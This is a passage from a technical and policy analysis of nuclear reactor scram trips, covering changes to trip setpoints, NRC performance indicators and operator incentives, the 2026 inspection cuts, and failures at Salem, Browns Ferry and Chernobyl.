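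The staff's estimate of how much a maintained turbine trip would improve the odds of a scram is much weaker than the rest of the calculation. They multiplied the failure probabilities of three backup trips as if the trips were independent, and got an improvement of about 1 in 100 trillion per demand. They left out common-cause failures, reasoning that better maintenance of one trip wouldn't change them. But the turbine trip takes its signal from oil pressure or valve position at the turbine, so it could still work after a shared failure in the reactor's pressure and temperature channels. Idaho National Laboratory later put the chance of such a failure at 2.7 per million. Using that number makes the improvement almost 3 million times larger, but it still prevents only about 0.006 core melts per million reactor-years if backups fail 1 time in 10. The staff's conclusion therefore still holds,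 although their estimate of the improvement is not credible.

By a rough estimate from the same numbers, deleting the turbine trip altogether would make a plant less safe. Each turbine stop would then have a 13 in a million chance of ending in a core melt through a stuck relief valve, while avoiding a scram lowers the chance of a core melt by only about 3 in a million. The two effects balance if the valve opens in about one turbine stop in nine. At Babcock & Wilcox plants the valve should open about once in 100,000 high-pressure scrams, so the early trip does little to protect against a stuck valve there. Whether an anticipatory trip is worth keeping therefore depends on the plant's other setpoints.

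### Low water in the steam generator

Westinghouse plants scram when the water in a steam generator falls to the "low-low" level. The owners studied two ways to relax this trip, according to *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors*.

One system automatically adjusts the allowance for instrument error in a low-water-level trip. The setpoint has to be above the level at which the reactor needs a scram, because the instruments may read too high. Their errors can be much larger after a pipe break fills the building with hot steam. A fixed setpoint has to allow for the worst error all the time, while the adjustable system can use a lower setpoint when conditions are normal.

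The other change lowers the limit that the safety analysis requires at low power. A time delay has this effect because the water level keeps falling while the timer runs. The main cause of false alarms at low power is a brief dip in level when cool water enters the steam generator, and the delay gives the level time to recover before the reactor scrams.

Delaying a trip is much safer at low power. A reactor at 10 percent power boils water away about a tenth as fast as one at full power, so a steam generator that would boil dry in two minutes at full power would last about 20 minutes at 10 percent. A one-minute delay at 10 percent power uses roughly as much water as a six-second delay at full power.

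Two things limit how long the steam generator low-low level trip can be delayed. A broken feedwater pipe can drain a steam generator quickly even at low power, so the analysis has to cover that accident as well as a simple loss of feedwater. The low-low level signal also starts the emergency feedwater pumps, so delaying the signal itself would delay both the scram and the replacement water.

The delay could prevent only trips at low power. Across the industry, 28 percent of balance-of-plant trips happened at or below 25 percent power. If Westinghouse plants followed that pattern, they had about 1.1 such trips per reactor per critical year in 1985, out of 3.9. Some of those had nothing to do with steam generator level, so the actual reduction must have been smaller.

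### The radiation monitor on the steam line

In a BWR, steam flows directly from the core to the turbine, so badly damaged fuel would release radioactive material into the steam lines. When monitors on those lines detected high radiation, they scrammed the reactor and closed the valves that seal the lines. In 1987 the NRC received a request to approve removing both functions, based on the report NEDO-31400, *Safety Evaluation for Eliminating BWR Main Steam Line Isolation Valve Closure Function*.

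A false signal from these monitors was worse than an ordinary spurious trip because it also closed the steam lines, which cut the reactor off from its condenser. The plant scrammed and lost its normal way of removing decay heat at the same moment.

The accident that matters most for this change is a rod drop, in which a control rod comes loose from its drive, sticks in the core and later falls out, causing a burst of power that can damage fuel. In Issue 90, the NRC staff estimated that rod drops needing a scram occur no more than 24 times per million reactor-years. Neutron detectors sense the burst directly, while the radiation monitors respond only after the fuel has failed and steam has carried radioactive material to them, so their scram signal adds little protection.

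Removing the valve closure is harder to justify, because closing the steam lines keeps radioactive material inside the reactor. The staff estimated a public dose of only 0.007 man-rem for a rod drop that damages 770 fuel rods. But BWRs had automatic closure at the time, and an estimate that assumes closure can't support removing it. The analysis has to show that the dose stays acceptable with the steam lines open, when operators and the equipment that treats condenser gas must limit the release.

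### Cutting power instead of scramming

A runback avoids a scram without changing any trip setpoint. The Babcock & Wilcox owners listed 47 successful runbacks at one station in 5.5 years of reactor operation before 1979:

| Disturbance | Successful runbacks | Starting power | Final power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine stop or loss of electrical load | 14 | 15–100% | 2–22% |
| Loss of one of two feedwater pumps | 14 | 100% | 55–75% |
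| Control rod dropped into the core | 4 | 100% | 50–60% |
| Sudden 10 percent increase in load | 4 | 17–90% | 27–100% |
| Sudden 10 percent decrease in load | 11 | 37–100% | 15–90% |

The first three rows are the most useful, because many plants would scram after these faults. Together, the faults occurred about six times a year at a single station. The owners did not list failed runbacks, so the table can't give a success rate. Some of the successful runbacks relied on the relief valve opening. After the 1979 changes, the loss of one feedwater pump nearly always ended in a scram.

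To recover this ability, the owners recommended that the runback reduce power at 25 percent per minute and stop at the level one feedwater pump can support. They had a second reason to work on the control system that performs the runback, because they had traced 165 scrams from 1973 to 1985 to failures in it, including bad input signals and human error.

A runback can also cause a scram if the turbine and the reactor don't slow down together. NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979) describes such a case in Florida. On August 3, 1979, Unit 3 scrammed after its turbine ran back. The turbine was taking less steam, so heat built up in the reactor's water until the pressure reached the trip point. Unit 4 also scrammed that day, when a voltage spike hit one protection channel while technicians were testing another.

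Combustion Engineering's power cutback system reduces power faster than an ordinary runback by dropping selected groups of control rods into the core within seconds while the rest stay up. This suits a sudden loss of load or of a feedwater pump, when power has to fall before the pressure does any harm. Tally and Weimer's simulations suggest why the speed matters, since their ordinary runback was already inserting rods as fast as it could during the first 30 seconds.

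German pressurized-water reactors have limitation systems, which form a separate layer between the normal controls and the protection system. If power, pressure or another quantity drifts out of its operating range, the limitation system can block rod withdrawal or reduce power before the quantity reaches a scram setpoint. Designers have to leave enough room between the operating range and the scram setpoint for the limitation system to work. Raising the Babcock & Wilcox pressure trip by 55 psi likewise gave runbacks more room, which made them more likely to succeed.

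### Accidents outside the analysis

An analysis of a relaxed trip can show that the plant still meets its limits only in the accidents analyzed, under the conditions assumed. In the Babcock & Wilcox simulation, the analysts excluded a total loss of feedwater and excessive injection of emergency cooling water, because either could open the relief valve whatever the trip setpoint. That is reasonable for comparing two setpoints, but it means that the 1 in 100,000 figure is not the chance of the valve opening in all disturbances.

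Analysts can also include the right accident but get its sequence wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The race to resolve the boiling water reactor safety limit problem* describes such an error in the analysis of a BWR pressure regulator that fails open and lets out too much steam. A safety limit requires power to be below 25 percent whenever reactor pressure is below 785 psig. Earlier analyses assumed that high water level would scram the reactor early enough to meet this limit. When General Electric corrected the assumption about which signal would come first, its calculations showed that pressure could fall below 785 psig before power dropped below 25 percent.

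This error mattered without any trip being relaxed, but it shows why a change to one trip needs a check of every accident in which that trip might act first, including those where the safety analysis credits a different trip. Anticipatory trips are especially easy to miss in this check because, by definition, the safety analysis does not credit them.

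## Whether counting scrams changes operators' decisions

Plant owners changed trip settings to alter what the automatic system did. Counting scrams may also alter what operators do, because the NRC's indicator includes scrams they start by hand. The indicator is part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the agency has used since April 2000 to inspect and rate operating reactors. Each indicator is rated green within its first limit, then white, yellow and red beyond it. Worse colors lead to more inspections, and owners pay for the inspectors' time.

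### The industry's objection

In March 2000, days before the new system started, senior NRC and industry managers met to discuss the scram count. Some industry representatives argued that including manual scrams in the count would send operators and their managers the wrong message. An operator watching feedwater fail might delay a scram and hope the plant recovered, because a scram would count against the plant.

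Such hesitation matters when the automatic scram fails and the manual switch is the backup. At Westinghouse plants, the switch bypasses the circuit-board failures expected in about 10 of every million demands. If hesitation raised the chance that operators fail to press it from the Idaho analysts' figure of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the reactor would fail to scram about 0.9 more times per million demands. Hesitation would do more harm in situations that no automatic trip covers, where the procedure relies on the operator alone.

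What an operator gains by waiting depends on what the indicator counts. WANO's worldwide measure counts only automatic scrams, which creates the opposite incentive.

| What happens in a disturbance | Added to WANO's count | Added to the NRC's count |
|---|---|---|
| Operators scram early by hand | 0 | 1 |
| Operators wait, and the protection system scrams | 1 | 1 |
| Operators wait, and the plant recovers | 0 | 0 |

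The NRC counts both manual and automatic scrams, so waiting improves a plant's score only if the plant recovers without a scram. If it would recover one time in five, waiting avoids 0.2 counted scrams on average. WANO counts only automatic scrams, so scramming early by hand avoids 0.8 in the same situation. WANO's rule therefore encourages the more cautious choice, but operators who always scrammed by hand just before the protection system acted could report no scrams at a plant with many faults.

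The incentive to wait should be strongest at plants close to the limit. For a reactor that runs all year, one more scram changes the color only if the reactor has already had three. A typical plant is in that position about 1 percent of the time, and a plant with four times the typical scram rate is in it about 18 percent of the time. Any hesitation would be concentrated at the plants with the most faults. But managers may care about every scram, whatever the color, which would spread the effect more widely.

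Lost electricity sales give operators' employers another reason to dislike scrams. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $1 million for each day it is shut down. Reactors have recently taken about 11 days on average to return to nearly full power, although some of that time goes to repairs the plant would have needed anyway. Plants would lose the same sales if the indicator left out manual scrams.

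### The pilot test

The industry proposed replacing "unplanned scrams" with "unplanned reactor shutdowns." The new indicator would count a shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, whatever the method, if the reactor shut down within 15 minutes of operators or equipment starting to insert rods or boron. A manual scram would still add one to the score, so most of the incentive to avoid one would remain.

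The 15-minute limit also created a new way to avoid the count, since a shutdown that took 16 minutes would not qualify. A failure to scram like the one at Browns Ferry, where the last rods went in after about 15 minutes, could go uncounted for the same reason.

Owners of 21 reactors volunteered for a six-month trial that began in October 2000. NRC (2002) reported the results:

- The owners reported the same eight scrams under both definitions.
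- NRC staff then checked the 92 scrams reported in 2000 before the trial and found 13 that the new definition would probably have missed, or about 14 percent.
- A simple clarification would have captured six of the 13. The working group of NRC and industry staff couldn't find a simple and effective one for the other seven.

The agreement in the trial was weak evidence that the two definitions were equivalent. If the new definition missed 14 percent of scrams, the two would still agree on eight scrams in a row about 30 percent of the time. The review of the 92 earlier scrams was more informative because it covered more than ten times as many.

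The NRC kept the old indicator because it judged that the replacement didn't resolve the worry about hesitation and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. That judgment is plausible, given that the replacement also counted manual shutdowns and added a time limit, but the pilot produced no evidence about it because the working group compared counts and did not observe operators' decisions.

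The trial's design could not have shown whether the new indicator would change operators' decisions. The NRC kept rating the pilot plants by the existing indicator throughout and set no limits for the new one, so operators had the same reason to avoid a manual scram as before.

A better test would measure how long operators take to scram once the plant reaches a condition that requires it. Plant computers record the times of both events. Researchers could compare the delays before and after April 2000, or compare plants that had already had three scrams in the past year with plants that had none. Operators have scrammed manually too late before, but a single delay can't show whether the operator was thinking about the count.

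National totals allow only a crude check of whether counting scrams makes operators hesitate to start one. Operators started roughly half of all scrams around 2000, judging by the NRC's 2003 review, and about two in five from 2006 to 2015. Hesitation would lower their share, but the earlier figure is too imprecise to establish a decline, and the mix of faults may also have changed.

### Scrams with complications

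From the start, the NRC had a second indicator for scrams in which the plant lost its normal way of removing heat. It covered three years of operation because such events are rare. Plant owners found the definition hard to apply. In the pilot, they reported two events under a revised definition and none under the existing one, although both should have counted under either. At earlier rates, the pilot plants would have been expected to have 2.42 such events in six months.

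Operators' own actions complicated the definition. Closing valves to control how fast the reactor cooled didn't count as losing normal heat removal if operators could reopen them, but closing the same valves to isolate a steam leak did. A correct response to a leak could therefore worsen the plant's score.

In 2007 the agency replaced this indicator with one for complicated scrams. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's reporting guideline, a scram at a PWR is complicated if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

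- Did two or more control rods fail to go in fully?
- Did the turbine fail to stop?
- Did an emergency electrical supply line lose power?
- Did the plant receive a signal to start emergency cooling?
- Was main feedwater unavailable, with no way to restore it under approved procedures?
- Did operators need another emergency procedure to complete their response?

BWRs have a similar list. The limit is one complicated scram in four quarters, so a second turns the indicator white.

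The main indicator counts a scram with stuck rods the same as a routine one, a gap that the question about control rods partly fills. The NRC also has an indicator for failures that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, including shutting down the reactor. Plants must report those failures even when no scram was needed, so this indicator can reveal a disabled shutdown system before a scram is needed.

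At the 2006–2015 rate of roughly 0.1 complicated scrams per reactor per year, a reactor has about a 0.5 percent chance of two in a year. A plant with four times that rate would have a 6 percent chance. A white result is therefore a fairly strong sign of trouble, but the indicator would miss most poor plants in any given year.

This indicator may also discourage operators from manually scramming the reactor while feedwater is failing, because the scram can count toward both indicators. A prompt scram matters most in these cases because the steam generators are already losing water. The question about emergency procedures raises a different problem, since operators can keep a scram off the list by not using an emergency procedure. No study has measured either effect.

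### Power changes and the 72-hour rule

Runbacks don't raise the scram indicator, but a companion indicator, unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours, counts changes of more than 20 percent of full power. Its limit is 6.0, twice the first limit for scrams. A runback from full power to 60 percent after a pump failure would count toward this indicator, so a plant that replaces scrams with large runbacks still has its faults recorded.

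Under the guideline, a power change is unplanned if it starts less than 72 hours after staff discover the problem that requires it. The limit is based on the time a plant typically needs to assess a fault and to prepare and approve the work. A change that starts after 73 hours counts as planned, so the rule gives plants an incentive to keep running a little longer with a known fault.

If a fault outside the reactor has a 5 percent chance per day of causing a scram, waiting three days gives it about a 14 percent chance. At a 3 in a million chance of core damage per scram, the delay adds about 0.4 in a million. That increase is small, and the extra time may let the staff plan a better repair. The risk of waiting rises quickly if the fault worsens from hour to hour or affects equipment needed after a scram. License conditions set separate deadlines for the most important safety equipment, which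 limits the harm the 72-hour rule can do.

If owners were delaying power cuts to avoid the count, a chart of cuts by time since the problem was discovered would show unusually few just before hour 72 and unusually many just after it. The indicator's data can't show this because owners report only the cuts that count.

The 20 percent limit also creates an incentive to stop just short of it. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, a runback left power just inside the limit. Operators then kept power between about 78 and 82 percent to allow for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up after a power cut. In a question submitted to the NRC, the industry argued that this later drift shouldn't count toward the 20 percent. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) recorded the question in April without an answer. Nothing in that account suggests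 that the operators chose that power level to avoid the count, but the dispute is over about two percentage points of power.

### The readiness of backup systems

Another group of indicators covers the equipment that has to work after a scram. The Mitigating Systems Performance Index has five parts: emergency power, high-pressure injection, heat removal, residual heat removal and the cooling water that supports them. For each, the calculation is roughly:

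- Index = added core damage frequency from time out of service + added core damage frequency from failures to start or run

Both terms measure the change from a baseline. The first limit is an increase of 1 in a million per year. If each scram adds a risk of 3 in a million, one scram every three years reaches that limit.

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index replaced older indicators that measured only how long equipment was unavailable. According to NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, the old limits did not account for differences in how much each system mattered to risk. One failure in a support system could also count once for every system that depended on it.

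This index gives operators little reason to delay a scram, because a scram doesn't raise it unless backup equipment then fails. The index can discourage maintenance, since taking a pump out of service for repair adds to the first term. But if a neglected pump later fails, the second term rises, so an owner can't improve the score for long by skipping repairs.

### Money and safety

The NRC had worried about financial incentives long before it rated plants by their scrams. Its July 1991 policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, addressed state programs that rewarded or penalized utilities according to how well their reactors ran. The Commission was concerned that some programs would encourage utilities to put short-term performance ahead of safety. It was particularly wary of short measuring periods and sharp thresholds between reward and penalty.

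Suppose a state penalizes a utility if its reactor produces less than 60 percent of its maximum output in a year. One day of lost production lowers the yearly figure by about 0.27 percentage points. A plant on track in late December to finish the year at 60.2 percent would fall below the threshold if it shut down for a day, so the utility would have a strong reason to postpone a repair until January. A program that used a three-year average and increased penalties gradually would greatly weaken that reason.

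The NRC's scram indicator has a sharp first limit and a measuring period of only a year, both of which the policy statement warned about. The penalty is more inspection rather than a direct fine, so the incentive is weaker than in the 1991 programs.

Better evidence comes from plant sales after states deregulated their electricity markets. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. A regulated utility could recover many of its costs from customers, while the new owners' profits depended more directly on how many hours their reactors ran. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and the merging of ownership to a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns. This pattern would worry a regulator, because owners could also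 achieve it by putting off shutdowns the plant needed.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares how safety records changed at plants that were sold and, over the same years, at plants that stayed with regulated utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes improvements that all plants shared. The measures included initiating events, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse after the sales.

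The comparison is stronger than most evidence on this question because states' decisions to deregulate had little to do with any one plant's safety record. One remaining problem is the small number of scrams. If each group had 50 reactors averaging one scram every two years, each group would have about 125 scrams in the five years before the sales and 125 in the five years after. A difference of less than about a third would then be hard to distinguish from chance.

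Hausman's measures also can't show whether operators hesitated to scram. If operators at the sold plants had become slower to scram, the number of scrams might have fallen, and the plants would have looked safer. The finding on workers' radiation exposure doesn't have this ambiguity, but it is little help in judging shutdown decisions. The study is good evidence against a general decline in safety under stronger financial pressure, but it can't rule out a small change in how quickly operators act.

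### Fewer inspections in 2026

In 2025 the NRC began revising the whole oversight process. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had required it to make inspections more efficient, and an executive order in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, proposed the first comprehensive review of the indicators since 2006. Under the proposal, NRC staff would develop new indicators to cover more of each plant's performance, then cut inspections in the areas those indicators covered.

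The staff dropped the first half of that plan. Industry representatives had told them that the agency already had access to enough plant data without new indicators. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed the inspection cuts anyway. He based them largely on trends in performance since 2000:

| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
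|---|---|---|
| Precursors (events or faults that noticeably raised the risk of core damage) | 2000 to 2024 | About 60 percent fewer per year |
| Scrams | First five years and since 2020 | About half as many per year |
| Inspection findings worse than green | 2000–2014 and since 2015 | About 70 percent fewer per year |
| Indicators worse than green | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | 86 percent fewer per year |
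| Routine inspection hours required at a site | 2000 and before the cuts | 7 percent fewer |

King argued that performance had improved much faster than inspection had decreased. He acknowledged that the trends couldn't show how many hours of inspection a plant needs. The precursors are his strongest evidence because they include failures of safety equipment that never led to a scram. The other measures are weaker evidence. Some of the drop in findings came from changes to the security ratings, and making protection less sensitive can lower the scram total.

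King also chose scrams as evidence because the data were objective and generally not open to interpretation. That is true of most scrams, but the indicators built on them depend on definitions. In the pilot, 13 of 92 events fell outside a reworded definition.

On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved the proposal. Together with changes made in 2025 and cuts then proposed for security inspections, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two PWRs had required 2,012 hours of routine inspection a year, so the cut would leave about 1,250. Each site still has at least two resident inspectors, who work there permanently. The new procedures took effect on July 1.

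Gavrilas's data support part of the case for cutting inspections. Equipment failures, follow-up of events and routine checks by resident inspectors revealed 65 percent of the 84 findings worse than green from 2015 to 2024. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Large engineering inspections therefore seem to have produced few of the most serious findings. They may still have prevented some serious problems by keeping owners careful, which a count of findings can't show.

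Several changes directly affect the evidence on scrams. The NRC staff ended two separate inspections, one of whether owners reported their indicators correctly and one of maintenance effectiveness, and moved their main elements into other procedures. Better maintenance was one of the likely reasons for the drop in scrams. Owners would find it hard to conceal a scram because they must report it to the NRC within hours. An error in the start time of a power reduction or in the hours a pump was unavailable is much easier to miss.

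The Commission also changed the consequences of a bad score. Before 2026, three white results in the same area of performance put a plant in a worse overall category. Four scrams in a year, two of them complicated, could produce two of the three. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the Commission stopped combining white results in this way in January. According to Gavrilas, no plant had reached the worse category that way since 2015. The change weakens the incentive to avoid a manual scram, so it addresses the objection of 2000 more directly than the replacement indicator did. However, several moderate warnings together no longer trigger the stronger response.

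The Commission's safeguards, set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), require the staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, with one assessment due in December 2028, and allow them to increase inspections again if safety declines significantly. Scram counts will be a weak guide to whether safety has declined significantly. Two and a half years at the recent rate would give about 100 scrams, compared with about 205 in the previous five years, so a rise of less than about a quarter would be within the range of chance.

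Restoring inspections would also require staff. In the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, the NRC hired 72 employees and lost 357, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). The government shutdown in October 2025 prevented the completion of some inspections planned for that year.

### Proposals to drop two indicators

In April 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to eliminate the complicated-scram indicator. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, made the case:

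- Every complicated scram already counts in the main indicator.
- NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, and the agency can send a larger team after a serious one.
- The indicator has only one limit, which the NRC set by looking for unusual plants because it couldn't tie the count to core damage frequency.
- Half of the eight questions about indicators that owners had submitted since 2022 concerned this one.
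- Some criteria don't fit newer reactors such as the two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which can cool the core without pumps.

The follow-up inspection is the strongest of these points, because inspectors can learn far more from examining one event than from the indicator. King said the NRC would continue to inspect these events individually. The complaint about AP1000s is also reasonable, but the agency could address it by changing the criteria for those reactors, as their owner proposed in 2025.

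The argument that complicated scrams are already counted is weaker. The main indicator counts a routine scram and a scram with no feedwater equally, although losing feedwater makes a scram much more dangerous. Two complicated scrams in a year would leave the main indicator green unless the plant had at least two other scrams. The criticism of the limit also applies to the main indicator's first limit, which the NRC chose in much the same way. The main indicator has higher limits tied to risk, but no reactor is likely to reach them.

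Dropping the indicator might remove one reason for operators to hesitate when feedwater is failing. Riti mentioned concerns about operators' decisions in describing the history of the earlier heat-removal indicator, but presented no new evidence that the current one affects those decisions.

The trade group submitted a second paper, which proposed eliminating the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. The industry had recommended revising or replacing the index several years earlier, and according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement* page, the staff were waiting for a formal proposal. The index is demanding to maintain because it requires detailed equipment records and a risk model for each plant. Inspectors can also examine a failed pump without it.

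The case for keeping the index is stronger than for the complicated-scram indicator. An emergency pump can become unreliable without causing a scram, so the main indicator would not show the problem. The index also combines small failures over three years, which separate inspections of each failure may not do. With fewer routine inspections, a slow decline in backup equipment would be easier to miss.

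The ROP Task Force's *FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed both proposals as under review on April 23. The July 23 meeting agenda in the NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026) still included an update on their status, and the agency scheduled its next public meeting on oversight for September 24. Under the staff's narrower plan, each indicator gets its own review, so the NRC could drop either one without first deciding what the remaining indicators and inspections need to cover together.

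## Incidents in which protection failed, was blocked or was used late

A scram count can't explain why a breaker stuck or why an operator waited. Investigators who interview the staff and take the equipment apart sometimes can. Three questions help decide whether an incident was a price of cutting scrams:

- Had someone disabled or delayed a trip, or had it broken?
- Did investigators find that people were trying to avoid a scram?
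- Would an earlier scram have changed the outcome?

At Browns Ferry in 1980, the shutdown equipment failed while operators were trying to scram the reactor, so they were not avoiding a scram. According to Lochbaum's *When Never Isn’t Quite Long Enough* (2015), the drives on each side of the core emptied into a shared discharge volume, so water left in one volume held back nearly half the rods. Investigators never found what had blocked the drain. An earlier scram would probably have met the same blockage with the reactor at higher power.

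### Salem Unit 1, February 1983

On February 22, 1983, a transfer between electrical supplies failed at Salem Unit 1. The plant lost equipment and indicators, and many alarms came on. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to work out what was happening before the shift supervisor ordered a manual scram. An operator accidentally pulled the handle off the scram switch, put it back and scrammed the reactor. This account comes from *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), which the NRC's executive director for operations sent to the commissioners.

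The protection system signaled for an automatic scram, but neither trip breaker opened. A manual scram followed so quickly that nobody noticed the failure, and the plant restarted the reactor. On February 25, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signaled for another scram. Both breakers stayed closed again, and the operators scrammed the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. They took about half an hour to realize that the automatic scram had failed. The plant's staff discovered the first failure on February 26, when questions from NRC inspectors led them to reread the computer printout.

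The manual switch worked because each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device opens the breaker when the device loses current, while the shunt device opens it when the device receives current. The automatic signal reached only the undervoltage device, but the manual switch operated both.

The undervoltage devices had stuck. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them and had no specific procedure for it. It had also had two warnings from Unit 2, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed to open in a real scram on January 6, 1983. Later that month, workers cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage devices on the Unit 1 breakers while a Westinghouse representative supervised. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review, and it did not follow Westinghouse's latest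 recommendations. Both breakers opened correctly on February 20, two days before the first failure.

Investigators found several possible causes that probably acted together, including dirt, poor lubrication, worn latches and corrosion from the January work. They considered wear from frequent use the most probable. Dircks also reported that Westinghouse rejected new breakers whose trip bar needed more than 31 ounces of force to lift, and that one Unit 1 breaker needed 38 ounces.

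Frequent testing may have contributed to the failures. The plant tested each breaker's undervoltage device, which the automatic signal used, every two months and operated the shunt device every week. The weekly exercise did not test the undervoltage device, but each operation shook and wore the mechanism. The NRC staff rejected the plant's proposal to keep the weekly exercise and had it test both devices monthly instead.

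Westinghouse tripped each replacement device 25 times, and the plant tripped it ten more times after installation. Thirty-five successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The plant also promised to trip one breaker 1,000 times with its undervoltage device on a test bench. If it never failed, that would rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent, and even 0.3 percent is far too high for a reactor trip breaker. These tests could catch a badly made device, but the plant still needed regular maintenance to keep the devices working.

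The trip had broken without anyone disabling it. Dircks's account treats the neglected maintenance as a management failure and does not link it to a wish to avoid scrams. A faster manual scram would not have changed the outcome. The NRC analyzed the most severe case, a total loss of feedwater with the rods still out, and found that pressure would stay within design limits if operators stopped the turbine within about a minute and a half. The Salem operators had scrammed the reactor in a third of that time or less.

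The operators were slow to start a scram that the reactor needed on February 25, partly because false indications had made them distrust the alarms. Some wanted to confirm an alarm with other instruments before acting on it. Tests after the event showed that they had some reason to, because a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could light the panel that announces a scram but be too short to open the breakers.

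The NRC told the plant to have operators scram by hand as soon as the panel and a second display both showed that a scram was being demanded, without first reassessing the whole plant. The staff also considered relying on the panel alone. This would cause some unnecessary scrams, but they judged these would be rare enough to accept.

### The rule on failure to scram

The dispute over failures to scram was already 14 years old when the Salem breakers failed. In February 1969, a consultant to the regulator's safety committee warned that one common cause could disable an entire protection system. In 1973, the regulator set a target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per reactor-year of a failure to scram with serious off-site consequences. The NRC relaxed the target to 1 in 1 million in 1978, according to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018).

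Neither target settled the matter, because nobody could measure whether plants met it. Some experts estimated the risk to be as high as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, while others put it well below the target. A 1977 article in the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, called the subject a "nonproblem," although two reactors had already failed to scram, at Kahl in Germany in 1963 and at Hanford in Washington State in 1970. Lochbaum reads the article as suggesting that analysts leave such failures out of the reliability statistics.

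The NRC proposed 10 CFR 50.62 in November 1981 and adopted it on June 26, 1984, 16 months after the Salem failures. The rule requires backup equipment that differs from the normal trip system, so that one cause is less likely to disable both.

| Reactors | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| All PWRs | A separate automatic system that starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine |
| PWRs by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering | A second automatic scram system as well |
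| BWRs | A second way to open the scram valves, an automatic stop for the recirculation pumps, and enough capacity to inject boron |

Stopping the turbine makes the water in the steam generators last longer, and emergency feedwater replaces it. Together, these limit the pressure rise even if the rods stay out. In a BWR, stopping the recirculation pumps lets more steam collect in the core. Steam slows neutrons less effectively than water, so power falls. Westinghouse plants did not need a second scram system, which fits the NRC's view that their backups were much more dependable than those at the other PWRs.

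At Salem, the new separate system could have protected the reactor even with both breakers stuck. At Browns Ferry, the new second way to open the scram valves would have sent water into the same full piping, but injecting boron would still have shut the reactor down.

Lochbaum thinks the rule did too little and came too late. He argues that the NRC's bulletins after Browns Ferry and Salem had already made plants fix the faults, and that scrams fell because plants were resolving their early problems. He is right that the rule did not cause the drop.

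His explanation for the drop is weaker, since aging seems to account for only part of it. Repairing the breakers also protects a plant only from a known fault. The separate system still works if the two circuit boards that feed the breaker coils fail together, and that joint failure was the largest item in the Idaho estimate for Westinghouse plants.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

Chernobyl is the best-known case of operators blocking trips. Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor that slows neutrons with graphite and carries heat away with boiling water. On April 26, 1986, a power surge destroyed the reactor while staff were testing whether a turbine could keep powering coolant pumps as it slowed down.

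That August, Soviet experts told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that operators had broken rules and switched off protection. The agency's safety advisory group largely accepted this in its first report and claimed that one of the blocked trips would have saved the reactor. The group reversed that judgment in its second report, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7. Much of the new evidence came from a Soviet commission that reported after the first account.

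| Protection | What the staff did | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it for about 11 hours at half power | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, although the commission found that it broke another procedure | None |
| Scram when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43, about 40 minutes before the test | Yes, at low power | Probably none |
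| Scram on low water in the steam drums | Left it at a lower setpoint | No | None, because the lower setpoint still worked |
| Turbine stop on low steam pressure | Lowered the setpoint | Yes | None |

The trips for high reactor power and for a fast rise in power stayed on. The IAEA still criticized the staff for disabling protection lightly, especially the emergency cooling, which they left off far longer than the test required.

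The scram on the loss of both turbines would have started the rods moving when the test began, a little before an operator pressed the scram button. It would probably not have saved the reactor, because inserting the rods could itself raise the power:

1. Operators had raised almost all the rods to their highest positions. Below each absorber hung a length of graphite, with 1.25 meters of water beneath it in the core.
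2. When a rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction sped up in the lower part of the core.
3. The extra heat produced more steam. In the state the reactor was in, more steam raised the power further.
4. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, several times as long as in American reactors. Fuel channels burst while the rods were about halfway down, and the rods jammed.

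The IAEA concluded that this effect was probably decisive, though it could not be certain what started the surge. It said the turbine trip might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, when the turbine stopped.

Engineers had discovered in 1983, at the Ignalina RBMK plant in Lithuania, that a scram could raise the reactor's power. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants that he intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and keep the rest at least half a meter inside the core. No one put this limit into the operating procedures, and the Chernobyl operators did not know about the effect.

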